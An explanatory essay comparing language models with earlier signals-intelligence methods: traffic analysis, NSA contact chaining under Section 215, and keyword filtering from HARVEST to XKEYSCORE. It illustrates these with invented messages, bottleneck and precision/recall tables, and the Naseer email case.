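# How much language models change mass surveillance compared with earlier signals intelligence

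## From interception to a message someone reads

Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, such as radar. States have gathered it in large volumes for more than a century. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson's study of the intelligence agencies' powers as Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, traces the British practice to the interception of messages on international cables in the First World War. Machines began sorting the material early on, but people still translated, read and interpreted it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some version of all these tasks. How much they change mass surveillance depends on which part of the work was limiting the rest.

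"Mass surveillance" means, roughly, watching all or much of a population without prior reason to suspect the individuals in it. People have long disagreed about whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, do this. Anderson holds that bulk collection is not mass surveillance, because any decent legal system restricts who may look at the data and why. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Privacy and Security Inquiry*, a British parliamentary investigation that reported in March 2015, also rejected the charge of blanket surveillance. It did so partly on the ground that GCHQ's staff read only a tiny percentage of what they collected, which was a fairly safe argument at the time. Critics whose views Anderson summarises consider collection and automatic filtering intrusive even if nobody ever looks at the data.

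### Terms

Content is the message itself, and metadata is data about it, such as sender, recipient, time, place and duration. The line between them is not always clear. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written for American policymakers, defines an email's subject line as content. The British committee found a grey area that included the web domains a person visits and a smartphone's location data, and wanted stronger safeguards for it than for ordinary metadata. Location tracking and cameras are otherwise separate from communications surveillance, and are relevant here only where someone combines their records with text.

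A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or email address, that an agency uses to pick out communications. Targeted collection acquires only the communications tied to a named person, account or device. The National Research Council gives the example of a filter that saves only email to or from an address found on an arrested terrorist's phone. Bulk collection acquires a whole stream or store of communications without the agency first naming whose it wants.

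In practice this is a sliding scale. For the National Research Council, what makes a collection "bulk" is the proportion of people in it who are not targets, however large or small the pile. The American executive order of October 2022, printed in the Federal Register (2022), looks instead at whether the agency acquired a large quantity of data without using specific identifiers or search terms. A filter set to keep every telephone call from France to Yemen would sweep in mostly strangers, so it looks like bulk collection on the first test and arguably escapes the second. (Lawyers also disagree about the moment at which "collection" happens.)

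A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can read, translate, summarise and answer questions about text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. Further training then fits the model to particular tasks. Some models also accept recordings and images. The same report warns that current systems still give false information at times and do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, which makes them less useful to an agency whose targets speak one of those languages. Models process text in units called tokens, and companies usually charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters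 of a word, per token in English, though the ratio differs in other languages.

### The stages

Most internet traffic crosses fibre-optic cables, in channels called bearers. The Intelligence and Security Committee put the number of bearers at around 100,000, and the number of emails crossing the internet at 204 million a minute. GCHQ could in theory access a small percentage of those bearers. It actually accesses a very small percentage of the ones it could, because processing the data takes resources, and it chooses those most likely to carry something relevant to national security. A great deal of traffic is therefore excluded before any filtering begins.

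The next step is filtering, for which Anderson describes two systems at GCHQ. One compares passing traffic, in near real time, with a list of "strong" selectors such as phone numbers and email addresses, keeps what matches and discards the rest. This is complicated because a single message travels in packets that may take different routes, and the system needs the metadata to reassemble the wanted ones. The other system runs on far fewer bearers. It discards the least promising material, then searches the remainder with queries that combine several criteria, each perhaps weak alone, to reduce false positives (items wrongly flagged as of interest).

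Transcription turns speech into text, and translation turns the text into a language the analyst knows. The National Research Council's model of the process has five steps (extract, filter, store, analyse, disseminate) and does not list translation separately. It should be a separate step, because a message in a little-studied dialect may never be translated.

Triage is deciding which of the surviving items a person will examine, and in what order. At GCHQ, one system gives analysts a list of search results, which they rank before opening any. The committee found that even when GCHQ knows communications relate to a known target, it cannot read them all.

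Reading means opening the message and working out what its author meant, including any slang or irony. Linking means comparing the message with other records. An American analyst typically starts with a "seed", an identifier already connected to a possible threat, and queries the databases for everyone in contact with it, then for any content. This builds a picture of a network, contact by contact. In the last stage, reporting, the analyst writes up the result and sends it to people who can act on it. American reports normally mask the names of US persons until a recipient gives a valid reason for wanting them.

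The three British agencies told Anderson that their stages overlap and that most of the time all of them are under way at once. A reader who finds a new phone number sends it back to the filter as a selector, and an agency short of linguists may well triage messages before translating them. The order still matters legally, because the European Court of Human Rights, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), treated the intrusion on privacy as increasing with each stage of bulk interception.

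### The bottleneck

A bottleneck is the stage of a process whose capacity limits the output of the whole. In an invented example, a small listening station intercepts 100,000 messages a day and its filter keeps 2,000. The linguists can translate 300, and the analysts can read 120. One in ten of the messages the analysts read deserves a follow-up. The staff who check other records and write reports can handle 40 follow-ups a day.

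| Change at the station | Messages read per day | Follow-ups found | Reports sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Interception doubles, and the filter keeps 4,000 | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as many linguists | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as many analysts | 240 | 24 | 24 |
| Ten times as many analysts | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Machines translate and read all 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |

Doubling interception or translation does not increase output, because the extra messages only lengthen the analysts' queue. Hiring analysts helps until they can read all 300 messages that the linguists translate, after which translation limits output. In the last row, machines increase reading almost seventeenfold, but reports rise only a little more than threefold, and nobody has time to check the remaining 160 follow-ups a day.

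The table overstates what the machines add. If triage works at all, the 120 messages the analysts were already reading were the most promising, and fewer than one in ten of the other 1,880 would yield a follow-up. The table also leaves out a cheaper improvement, which is better filtering or triage. Analysts would read no faster, but if the useful share of their 120 messages rose from one in ten to one in five, the station would send 24 reports with the same staff.

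In their official accounts of GCHQ in the 2010s, both the committee and Anderson describe more selected material than analysts could open, which suggests that human attention was a real limit. But Anderson also records the committee's surprise at learning that the main value of bulk interception to GCHQ lay in the information associated with communications, more than in their content. If so, an agency could learn a lot while reading very little, and a machine that reads everything adds less than the table suggests.

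Expectations of machines were modest until recently. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, a 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, is a fair baseline for what came afterwards. It identified as promising uses machine translation, the filtering and triage of bulk material, and software for drawing conclusions about individuals' behaviour, but it found no use that could replace human judgement.

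### Five measures of change

"How much change" could mean several things, and a machine may score well on one of them and badly on another.

- The share of collected material that anyone or anything examines. The denominator matters a good deal: the station's 120 messages are 6% of what its filter kept and 0.12% of what it intercepted. So does the examiner, since a program's pass over a message is not the same event as a person's reading of it.
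- The cost per item, in wages or in computing.
- The delay between interception and understanding. A warning that comes out of the translation queue after the attack is only history.
- The kinds of question an analyst can ask. The National Research Council's examples of queries include calls from a given number after a given date, and emails containing the words "poison gas". Filters that work during collection have to be simpler still, because they run on the traffic as it arrives. "Who in this province is losing patience with the governor?" names no identifier and no fixed phrase, so the older systems had no direct way to put it.
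- The errors, which include the innocent message flagged, the dangerous one missed, and the mistranslation that nobody catches because nobody else looks at the original.

The first two are the easiest to measure and get most of the attention. The last is probably the hardest to measure, since an agency seldom learns what it missed.

### Three test messages

Three invented messages make it possible to compare one method with another. All of them are in a foreign dialect that has little written text and that few of the agency's linguists speak. Imagine each one sent twice, once typed and once as a voice recording. In English they run:

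- The invitation: "Both families have agreed. The wedding is on Friday after sunset. Be ready, and bring your cousins." The sender is getting married.
- The plot: "Both families have agreed. The wedding is on Friday after sunset. Be ready, and bring your cousins." The sender is going to set off a bomb.
- The complaint: "This governor is killing our town. The money for the well is gone and nobody will answer for it." The sender is angry about a well and threatens no one.

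The identical wording of the first two is less contrived than it looks. On 3 April 2009 Abid Naseer, a Pakistani student in Manchester, emailed a contact in Peshawar that two families had agreed to hold the nikah, an Islamic wedding, between the 15th and the 20th of the month, and told him, "You should be ready between those dates." Just Security's *A Terrorist Conspiracy Via Email* reconstructs the case from the trial. Prosecutors said that the wedding was code for a car bombing at a shopping centre and that the women's names in his earlier emails stood for bomb ingredients, with "Nadia" meaning ammonium nitrate. Naseer, who defended himself, told the jury that he had been looking for a wife. British police had arrested him five days after the email, but British prosecutors brought no charges because they lacked evidence of training, research or the purchase of explosives. An American jury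 convicted him in 2015, and he was sentenced to 40 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Al-Qaeda Operative Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*.

The evidence that settled what "wedding" meant came largely from outside the email. Naseer's contact used the same account to write to Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway. Zazi testified that the contact had taught him the same code, and his own message had been "The marriage is ready." British officers who watched Naseer for weeks never saw him with a woman, and a former girlfriend testified that he had called off their wedding in late March. Reading the email could raise the question, but answering it required linking the email to this other evidence. From the text alone, a clerk with a word list or the best language model of 2026 could only guess whether it was about a wedding or a plot.

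The complaint has "governor" and "killing" in one short sentence, so an agency looking for bombs could easily flag it by mistake, but for a government that wants to know who is grumbling, it is a correct result. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier research that language models could cut the cost of mass surveillance and censorship, including the automatic classification of political dissent, and that people who believe they are being monitored start to censor themselves.

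## Traffic analysis: what can be learned without reading

Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from metadata and patterns of contact, without reading content. A 1943 American staff study defined it as information from studies "not including the actual texts of the messages", according to *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, an article in the NSA journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*. Codebreaking produces deciphered text that somebody still has to read, whereas a traffic analyst can follow a station even if nobody can decipher its messages. Codebreakers also needed traffic analysis, because most decrypted messages were not fully intelligible until analysts had worked out who was sending them to whom, as Whitlock (2023), a retired US Navy captain, explains.

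Traffic analysis never fully excluded reading messages. The terminology that Britain and the United States adopted by 1943 counted plain-language chatter and low-grade codes as part of traffic analysis, so wartime analysts did read some of what they intercepted.

### From call signs to card files

An eavesdropper could learn a good deal from a military radio message of the 1940s without reading its text. The operator sent a call sign (the letters and figures that identified the station), an addressee, a priority, a time and a length. Receivers in different places could take bearings on the transmitter and locate it where the bearings crossed. With enough messages and bearings, an analyst could draw the "net", showing which station gave instructions and which ones answered. Because armies communicate along the chain of command, this drawing was roughly an organisation chart.

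Traffic analysis could be done with little equipment, as it was in the Philippines in the winter of 1941–42. When Japan attacked, Lieutenant Howard Brown switched the US Army's intercept station in Manila from diplomatic to military traffic. By mid-February the unit was working in a tunnel on the island of Corregidor with eleven men and four receivers. The Allies did not break the Japanese army's codes until 1943, but according to *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, Brown's men worked out that one Japanese air network had a control station on Hainan and 14 outstations, though they could locate only two of the 14. They warned anti-aircraft gunners when and from where reconnaissance planes would come, and the gunners shot down six. They also followed the invasion force on land and told General MacArthur's intelligence staff where it might move next. The Japanese made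 this easier by continuing to use the same call signs and frequencies.

Army analysts in Virginia later located every Japanese division south of Manchuria by studying the traffic between field units and headquarters. They treated changes in message volume as a sign of coming movement, which worked on land but mostly failed for convoys at sea. Whitlock writes that traffic analysis has little if any effectiveness against a target that keeps radio silence.

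The 1943 study listed "probable intention" among the things analysts could derive. That was a reasonable claim about an army, which has few reasons to mass divisions near a front. Civilians call each other for many more reasons, so their intentions are harder to infer from the pattern of calls.

All this depended on filing. In Australia, analysts kept card files that indexed every frequency their intercept companies copied. Punched cards came from codebreaking. In a panel discussion, *Growing Up With Computers at NSA*, veterans of the NSA and its predecessors recalled that the Navy's codebreakers borrowed their first punched-card machines in 1931 and the War Department's codebreakers in 1935. They used the machines, among other things, to print indexes of how often each code group occurred and in what context. Punched cards can also record who sent and received each message. With one card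 per message, sorting by sender groups each station's messages, and sorting those by recipient produces a list of the station's contacts.

By the end of the war the Army's machine branch had about 400 machines and more than 1,200 people. Howard Campaigne, a former head of research at the NSA, told the panel that machines had since become millions of times faster than people but had reduced staff in only a few isolated cases. The agency had taken on more work instead.

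### Contact chaining under Section 215

A database query does the card sorter's job almost at once, and an analyst can run it again on its own results, a method called contact chaining. The best-documented example is the NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records, which ran on presidential authority from late 2001 and on court orders under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act from May 2006. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the program in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, explained how the program worked in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

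Certain telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their calling records every day, most of them for calls wholly within the United States. A record gave the two numbers and the date, time and duration of the call. It contained no names and no speech. The NSA kept the records for five years, and an analyst who wanted to use them went through these steps:

1. The analyst proposes a starting number, the "seed". One of 22 designated officials must find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number is associated with terrorism.
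2. The software returns every number that has been in contact with the seed (the first hop).
3. It returns every number in contact with any of those (the second hop).
4. It does the same once more (the third hop), and blocks any attempt at a fourth.

If everyone has 75 contacts who are not already in the chain, the first hop from a seed reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625, and the third 421,875. The NSA used a little under 300 seeds in 2012. On the same assumption, 300 seeds would reach more than 126 million numbers.

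In late 2012 the court also approved an automated version, which ran the chains for every approved seed and put the results in a repository called the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even using phone numbers that were not under suspicion. Every search outside the store had to begin with a seed or another specific search term. By contrast, the NSA's SKYNET classifier scored phone users on their patterns of behaviour.

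The figure of 75 is hypothetical. In real networks, friends tend to know each other, so many second-hop contacts are already first-hop contacts and the chain grows more slowly. But some numbers have a huge number of contacts, and a chain that reaches one grows much faster. (This is one reason the NSA could strip out "high volume" numbers.) *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023) measured the result using a month of records from a real mobile network of 1.4 million people. Starting from a random 0.01% of the phones, or about 140, two hops exposed 18.6% of the communications in the network and three hops exposed 86.6%. Multiplying 140 by 421,875 gives 59 million people, about forty times as many as the network contained, so the simple arithmetic can't be used to count people at that scale. It is still right that three hops from a few seeds take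 in most of a population. However, the seeds in this experiment were random, and real suspects who know one another would probably expose less.

The extra hops do have an analytical purpose. In one of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's examples, suspect A calls B, about whom nothing seems unusual, but B's records show contact with C, who already interests the agency. The second hop links A to C and gives the agency a reason to look at B. In another example, A often calls D, E and F. E and F also call each other, always around the time one of them has spoken to A, while D has no visible tie to either. An investigator with time for only two of the three would pick E and F, a choice that A's own records would not have suggested.

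### What the programme achieved

The intelligence agencies credited their surveillance programmes with 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved Section 215. The Board examined those 12 in detail and sorted them by how the records had helped, counting some cases in more than one category.

| Help from the phone records | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
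| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Directly helped discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. The Board concluded that the programme had shown "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism.

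The bulk phone records played no part in stopping Zazi's subway plot, though officials had often cited it as evidence of the records' value. In September 2009, the NSA intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda courier it was monitoring, in which an unknown person in the United States asked urgently about the right mixture of ingredients for explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi with a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge. The phone records only supplied corroborating information about an accomplice whom investigators already knew.

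The Board's finding is evidence against collecting everyone's phone records, but only weak evidence against analysing contacts, which the FBI was doing all along. The Board was asking what bulk collection added to the ordinary method, in which the FBI demands one suspect's records from the phone company. In nearly every case, the ordinary method had produced the same contacts or could have done so.

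The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found the NSA's phone records programme unlawful and recommended ending it. The Board noted in a later review that President Obama first required a judge to approve each seed, the number from which a search starts. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's central store, left the records with the phone companies and limited searches to two hops from the seed.

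### Does metadata make reading unnecessary?

Contact records can reveal the subject of a conversation, and they are available even when the message is encrypted. They come in fixed fields that a machine can sort without understanding anything. If someone calls a cancer clinic, then a sister, then a solicitor who draws up wills, an eavesdropper can work out most of what the calls are about without hearing them.

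The Intelligence and Security Committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ found the main value of intercepting communications in bulk in the "information associated with those communications". This category was wider than metadata and included what the committee called content-derived information, such as a second email address that a suspect mentions. Software has to process the message itself to extract such details, and British law at the time treated them as content. The finding therefore supports only the claim that GCHQ's analysts got more from details that software extracted from communications than from reading them through.

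A year later Anderson noticed that GCHQ's statement on the usefulness of bulk interception did not mention the value of content, and asked whether the warrants needed to cover content. GCHQ replied that metadata helped it decide which content to open, and that some of its searches used criteria drawn from content, for example to find people who might be breaking UN sanctions. Anderson also reported that two thirds of GCHQ's highest-grade reporting from intercepted material was based on content, as were six of the 13 case studies on bulk interception he examined.

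These findings are compatible because they measure different things. The committee was describing how bulk interception is mostly used, to find people and patterns. Anderson's two-thirds figure covers only the highest-graded reports. To earn that grade, a report must be able to do something such as change government policy, add detail about a threat to life or keep an agent safe, and Anderson notes that this usually requires knowing what a communication meant, not just that it happened. The grade therefore favours content almost by definition, and the figure may not hold for routine reports. Both findings also depend on what GCHQ chose to show, although Anderson's team could inspect the underlying documents and question the analysts.

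How much metadata reveals also depends on the target. GCHQ told Anderson that 95% of the cyber-attacks on Britain that the agencies detected in the first half of 2016 were found only through metadata from bulk interception. An attack on a computer network consists largely of machines contacting other machines, so the pattern of contacts often reveals most of what happened. A human conspiracy also leaves a pattern, but it can be hard to distinguish from that of a family or a five-a-side football team.

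### The three messages

Because traffic analysis doesn't involve reading or listening to messages, it makes no difference whether they are typed or spoken, or whether they are in a dialect that would slow a translator. Traffic analysis can process an invitation, a plot or a complaint within moments of it being sent.

An analyst might notice the plot because its sender is two hops from a seed, but might also notice the invitation if one of the bridegroom's cousins once sold a car to a suspect. The wider calling pattern would help somewhat, because a wedding usually sets off calls among dozens of relatives, a hall and a caterer, while a cell may consist of four phones that call only each other. An experienced analyst would often guess right. But plotters also call their families, some weddings are small, and the records contain nothing that settles a doubtful case.

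Traffic analysis would have had about the same result with Abid Naseer's email. After Zazi wrote to the same account in September 2009, contact records could have linked the two men without anyone reading their messages, but the records could not have shown what either man meant by "marriage".

Traffic analysis would not reveal the complaint if its sender wrote to a brother. If the sender wrote to a known opposition organiser, a government that maps dissent would pick up the contact and might not care what the message said. Traffic analysis is good at finding people who organise but detects almost none of those who only complain.

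### What a language model adds

A language model adds almost nothing to the contact graph itself, the map of who has been in touch with whom. Building the graph requires matching and counting records, which databases do exactly, almost instantly and with little computation, and a model would do it worse. If each of the 421,875 numbers at the third hop made 100 calls in a month, and each record took up 30 tokens, the model would have to process more than a billion tokens to cover one month of one seed's chain, and it might still miscount. It makes more sense for the model to turn an analyst's question into a database query and leave the counting to the database, which saves the analyst some training and typing.

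If the agency also holds content, a model can add links between people that the records lack. A message that says "give the money to my uncle, he has no phone" connects its sender to a man who appears in no call record. A model may also be able to identify who is behind an anonymous account from its writing style. Both methods require reading content, so they go beyond traffic analysis.

The larger gain from language models is in explaining a pattern once the database has found it. The Board observed that limited time and resources may keep investigators from ever examining some of a suspect's contacts. Chaining has always produced more names than analysts could look into, and 5,625 numbers at the second hop is far too many for a team. A model with access to the messages and other files could write a paragraph on each number, suggesting, for example, that one cluster is a taxi firm, another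 is a family planning a wedding, and four other people have no evident reason to know each other. Most of these paragraphs would be about innocent people, whom analysts previously had no time to examine.

Without the content of the calls, a language model is missing the same information as a human analyst. Given only the timing of the calls among A, E and F, it could write a convincing account of a dispatcher with two drivers or of a commander with two couriers, but neither account would be evidence. An agency that can see who is talking but cannot decrypt what they say still faces the same limit Brown did on Corregidor, although it can store and search its records far more easily.

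## Keyword selection: picking messages by the words in them

Keyword selection means picking out communications that contain listed words or phrases. It differs from selection by identifier, which looks for a particular phone number or email address. An agency can use an identifier only if it already has a person or account in mind. To choose keywords, it only has to guess which words plotters would use, so keyword selection can in principle find a plotter who has no contact with any known suspect.

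The NSA found Zazi by identifier, because he wrote to an address it was already monitoring. Nobody needed a list of chemicals.

Some of the confusion comes from identifiers that appear in the body of a message. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target foreigners abroad with help from American companies. Until 2017, the NSA also used it to collect emails that merely mentioned a target's address in their text. To find them, it scanned the content of strangers' messages, but only for addresses. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on Section 702 explains that analysts may not use words such as "bomb" or "attack" as selectors under the program. Keyword selection mostly happens in bulk collection, where the agency has many strangers' messages and no name to start from.

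### HARVEST

The idea is older than the computer. *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) describes the indexes that American codebreakers printed from punched cards in the 1930s as an early form of what programmers later called "Key Word in Context". Samuel Snyder worked for the NSA and its predecessors from 1936 to 1964 and had supervised their punched-card equipment.

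IBM delivered the HARVEST computer to the NSA in early 1962, and the agency used it until 1976. It was a variant of a machine IBM was building for the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted fast arithmetic. *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (Snyder, 1964) explains that the NSA cared less about arithmetic than about running logical tests on very large volumes of data.

HARVEST's special feature was its "streaming mode", which drew two streams of characters from memory, compared or combined them one character at a time, and sent a third stream back. In a keyword search, one stream could be the messages and the other the material to check them against. Circuits called match stations detected preset characters without slowing the flow. A counter tallied chosen events and sent a signal when the tally reached a threshold, which could change how the machine treated the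 characters that followed.

HARVEST had hardware for table look-up, a quicker method than checking each message against every listed term in turn, which would have been far too slow. In table look-up, characters from the message formed an address in the computer's memory. The machine went straight to that address and read what was stored there, much as a person looking up "bomb" in a dictionary opens it at B without reading A. Where a yes or no was enough, each entry needed only one bit of memory.

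The best-known figure for HARVEST's speed comes from a New York Times blog post of 2013, which i360Gov republished. The computer checked upwards of seven million messages, each roughly 500 characters long, against a list of 7,000 words and phrases, and it finished in 3 hours 50 minutes. That is 3.5 billion characters in 13,800 seconds, or about 254,000 characters a second. (For a language model, the same text would be roughly 875 million tokens.)

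The post's only source for this is "one efficiency report from the 1960s", and neither of Snyder's histories mentions the run. But the hardware was easily fast enough. Snyder gives the streaming unit's speed as 0.3 microseconds per character, or 3.3 million characters a second, and the tape drives could supply 1.1 million a second. The reported run needed about 8% of the streaming unit's speed and less than a quarter of the tape drives'. The programmers probably used table look-up or something like it, because testing 3.5 billion positions against 7,000 terms one at a time would take 24.5 trillion comparisons, or 85 days at the streaming unit's full speed.

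By the early 1960s a machine could check text against a long list very quickly. Getting the text into the machine was harder. Snyder wrote in 1964 that the NSA's way of converting paper into computer-readable form had not improved, and that the agency still employed "a small army" of people to punch cards and tape. He also recalled that analysts kept wanting new ways to attack ever-larger volumes of data, and that the engineers never seemed to catch up, however powerful the new equipment was.

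### Moving the list to the listening station

HARVEST was at headquarters, so messages had to reach headquarters before it could process them. According to the NSA's official history of the Cold War, intercept sites sent raw traffic to Washington by courier, which took weeks, and sent only summaries by wire. In 1961 Juanita Moody, a division chief, told colleagues that they were doing a tremendous job of "producing history" but were not producing intelligence. The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis added to the pressure for speed, while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pushed the agency to cut costs.

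The NSA decided to put machines at the intercept sites. One was a modified teletype for operators copying Morse code by hand. It had extra keys for marking details such as call signs, and it punched a paper tape that a computer could read, so nobody had to type the message again.

Flexscop, a collection system of the 1960s, went further. According to the official history, reprinted in Gray's *NSA Used UNIVAC Computers* (2015), a computer at the site converted the radio signal into text, scanned unencrypted transmissions for keywords and raised an alarm when it found one. The operators then gave that message special processing and forwarded it. The computer was a Univac 1224. Snyder describes one version as a six-foot-high cabinet that could handle 16 streams of data at once.

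HARVEST's run made a large number of messages searchable, whereas Flexscop shortened the wait for messages that set off the alarm, from weeks to perhaps minutes, but not for the rest. Flexscop also suited teleprinter signals better than hand-sent Morse, because teleprinters send characters at a regular rate, which a computer can follow easily, while the length of a dot or dash varied from one Morse operator to the next.

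By the 1970s the NSA also had a pair of larger Univac computers scanning huge volumes of unencrypted commercial traffic against what the official history calls "word dictionaries". (A name can be a keyword too, and from the early 1960s to 1973 the agency kept a "watch list" of certain Americans, as the Senate's Church Committee found.)

### ECHELON's Dictionaries

The word "dictionary" became famous in the late 1990s through ECHELON, a system the NSA and its partners used to intercept international satellite communications. The investigative journalist Duncan Campbell (1999) described its "Dictionary" computers in a report for the European Parliament. Each held a long list of names, topics, addresses and telephone numbers, compared incoming messages with it, and automatically forwarded the matches. Campbell likened this to an internet search engine.

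Much of a Dictionary, then, was not made up of ordinary words. An agency with a list of its targets' phone numbers would usually have had more useful messages to forward than an email containing the word "bomb", although many newspaper readers came to believe that such an email would alert a spy. Campbell complained in *Inside Echelon* that much of the writing about the system was exaggerated or wrong. Telepolis' *Echelon and its role in COMINT* (2001), a paper prepared for the Parliament's committee on ECHELON, makes the same complaint about most press reports.

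Campbell's 1999 report also stated that machines could search faxes, telexes and emails, but that after thirty years of research there was still no effective system for picking out telephone calls by the words spoken in them. The Parliament's committee concluded in its own report, published in July 2001, that ECHELON existed but that its capabilities were probably not nearly as extensive as some of the media had assumed. Satellites carried only a small share of traffic in the busiest regions, and the number of people needed for the final analysis also limited what the system could do.

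### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a keyword list works. Precision is the share of selected messages that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant messages that the list selects.

The invented listening station again intercepts 100,000 messages a day, and its analysts can read 120. In this example, 50 of the messages concern a planned bombing, which is far too many for a real station but keeps the numbers easy. The analysts start with one keyword and then add more. The last column is based on the analysts opening 120 of the selected messages at random, or all of them if there are fewer.

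| Keywords | Messages selected | Relevant messages selected | Precision | Recall | Relevant messages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "detonator" | 40 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| also "bomb", "explosive" | 600 | 30 | 5% | 60% | 6 |
| also "attack", "kill" | 4,000 | 36 | 0.9% | 72% | about 1 |
| also "wedding", "ready" | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% | 90% | fewer than 1 |

If any listed word is enough to select a message, adding a word can never lower recall, because the longer list still selects every message the old one did. But it nearly always lowers precision, because analysts start with the few words that plotters use and other people don't, and then move on to words that everybody uses. The last two keywords brought in 5,000 more messages, nine of them relevant.

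The last column matters most to the station. The longest list catches more than twice as many relevant messages as "detonator" alone, but the analysts read almost none of them. Good triage would reduce this problem, but it would then be doing the selection that the keywords were meant to do. When people do the reading, a short list that misses most of the relevant messages can be more useful than a long list that catches nearly all of them. If a machine could read all 9,000 messages competently, the longest list would be the best one.

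An agency can measure precision by reading the messages it selected, which tells it fairly well how much of its analysts' time a keyword list wastes. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on messages that nobody has read, so the agency can have almost no idea what the list misses. With the three-word list, 20 relevant messages remain among the 99,400 that weren't selected. Analysts would have to read about 5,000 of those, picked at random, to expect to find one, and that would take the station's whole staff 41 days.

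### Combining criteria

The usual way to reduce noise is to require a message to meet several conditions at once. If the station selects messages containing "bomb" or "explosive" only when they also come from a particular province, the three-word list might select 100 messages instead of 600 and keep 24 of the 30 relevant ones. Precision rises to 24% and recall falls to 48%. The analysts can read all 24 relevant messages, which is better than any row in the table.

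XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching internet traffic that Snowden's documents made public in 2013, works largely this way. A 2010 training document gives the example of an analyst looking for people on iPhones who use a particular encryption program written by al-Qaeda supporters. *More about the NSA's XKEYSCORE* (Schneier, 2015) discusses the "fingerprints" that analysts could use to find the program's traffic. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had argued a year earlier that the NSA benefited when al-Qaeda used its own software, because nothing attracts attention like encryption designed for terrorists. The program's fingerprint is close to an ideal keyword because almost nobody else's traffic contains it, and it works even though the message itself is unreadable.

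XKEYSCORE also let analysts choose search terms after messages had been collected. According to NSA slides from 2008, another database, PINWALE, held content that the agency had selected using "dictionary" terms, so someone had to add a term to the list before the message was intercepted. PINWALE could store material for up to five years, while XKEYSCORE kept everything its collection sites took in, but only for a few days. An analyst who learned on Thursday that "wedding" was code for a bomb could search for the word in Monday's traffic, but not in last month's.

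To find a terrorist cell with no connection to any known identifier, the same slides suggest that analysts look for anomalies, such as people using encryption, searching the web for suspicious material, or writing in a language unusual for their location. These are crude proxies for meaning. Many German speakers in Pakistan, for example, are engineers, aid workers, or people married to Pakistanis.

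Britain's filtering of internet cables combined selection by identifier with selection by keyword. One GCHQ system used a list of "strong" selectors, which were identifiers rather than ordinary words. Its other system ran queries that combined several criteria, some drawn from content, which could include words.

Filtering in stages saves computing, because the slower tests run only on messages that pass the quick ones, but each stage also loses some relevant messages. Suppose GCHQ's chosen cables carry half of the relevant messages, the first rough filter keeps 80% of those, and the queries find 60% of what remains. Recall is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%, and better queries can't recover the messages that travelled on other cables.

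### The wedding and the well

A keyword filter cannot distinguish a wedding invitation from a message about a bomb plot written in identical words. Any list or combination of keywords that selects one also selects the other. A list of bomb vocabulary would miss both messages. If the list included "wedding", it would select them along with messages from everyone else getting married that month. Adding the sender's location or phone number might separate the two, but the filter would then be relying on that information rather than the words.

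Keyword selection fails in a different way on the complaint about the well. A government looking for discontent would probably list words like "protest", "corrupt" and "resign", none of which appear in the message. Its angriest phrase, "nobody will answer for it", contains only harmless words. If the government also has a list for violence, "killing" might select the message, and an analyst looking for assassins would open it and find a complaint about a well.

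All of this holds only if the list is in the right dialect. An English list selects nothing from any of the three, and neither does a list in the national language if the dialect has its own word for "wedding". The filter can't search the voice recordings until a person or software transcribes them.

### Knowing the word in advance

Some of these gaps can be partly fixed. A filter can accept any ending on a word, or a few wrong letters, and an analyst can add synonyms. Spelling is a bigger problem than it might seem, especially for names and terms from another alphabet. Schneier's short post about the al-Qaeda encryption program spells the program's name two ways, "Mojahedeen" in the NSA's query and "Mujahedeen" in Schneier's own text. A filter that accepted only one of these spellings would miss the other. A dialect that is rarely written may have no standard spelling, and people typing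 it on phones will each make up their own.

Every repair makes the keyword list longer, which lowers precision, and helps only with words that somebody has thought of. Naseer wrote of a "nikah" and Zazi of a "marriage", and investigators now know that both words belonged to the same code. In April 2009 an analyst would have had to guess that a word for marriage was worth searching for and then think of the Islamic term as well. If the plotters had agreed on "exam" or "cricket match", searches for marriage terms would have missed their messages. Allusion is even harder to search for, because there may be no agreed code word to discover. "What we talked about at your uncle's" could refer to a bomb or to a loan, and a search for the phrase would find only people who happened to use it.

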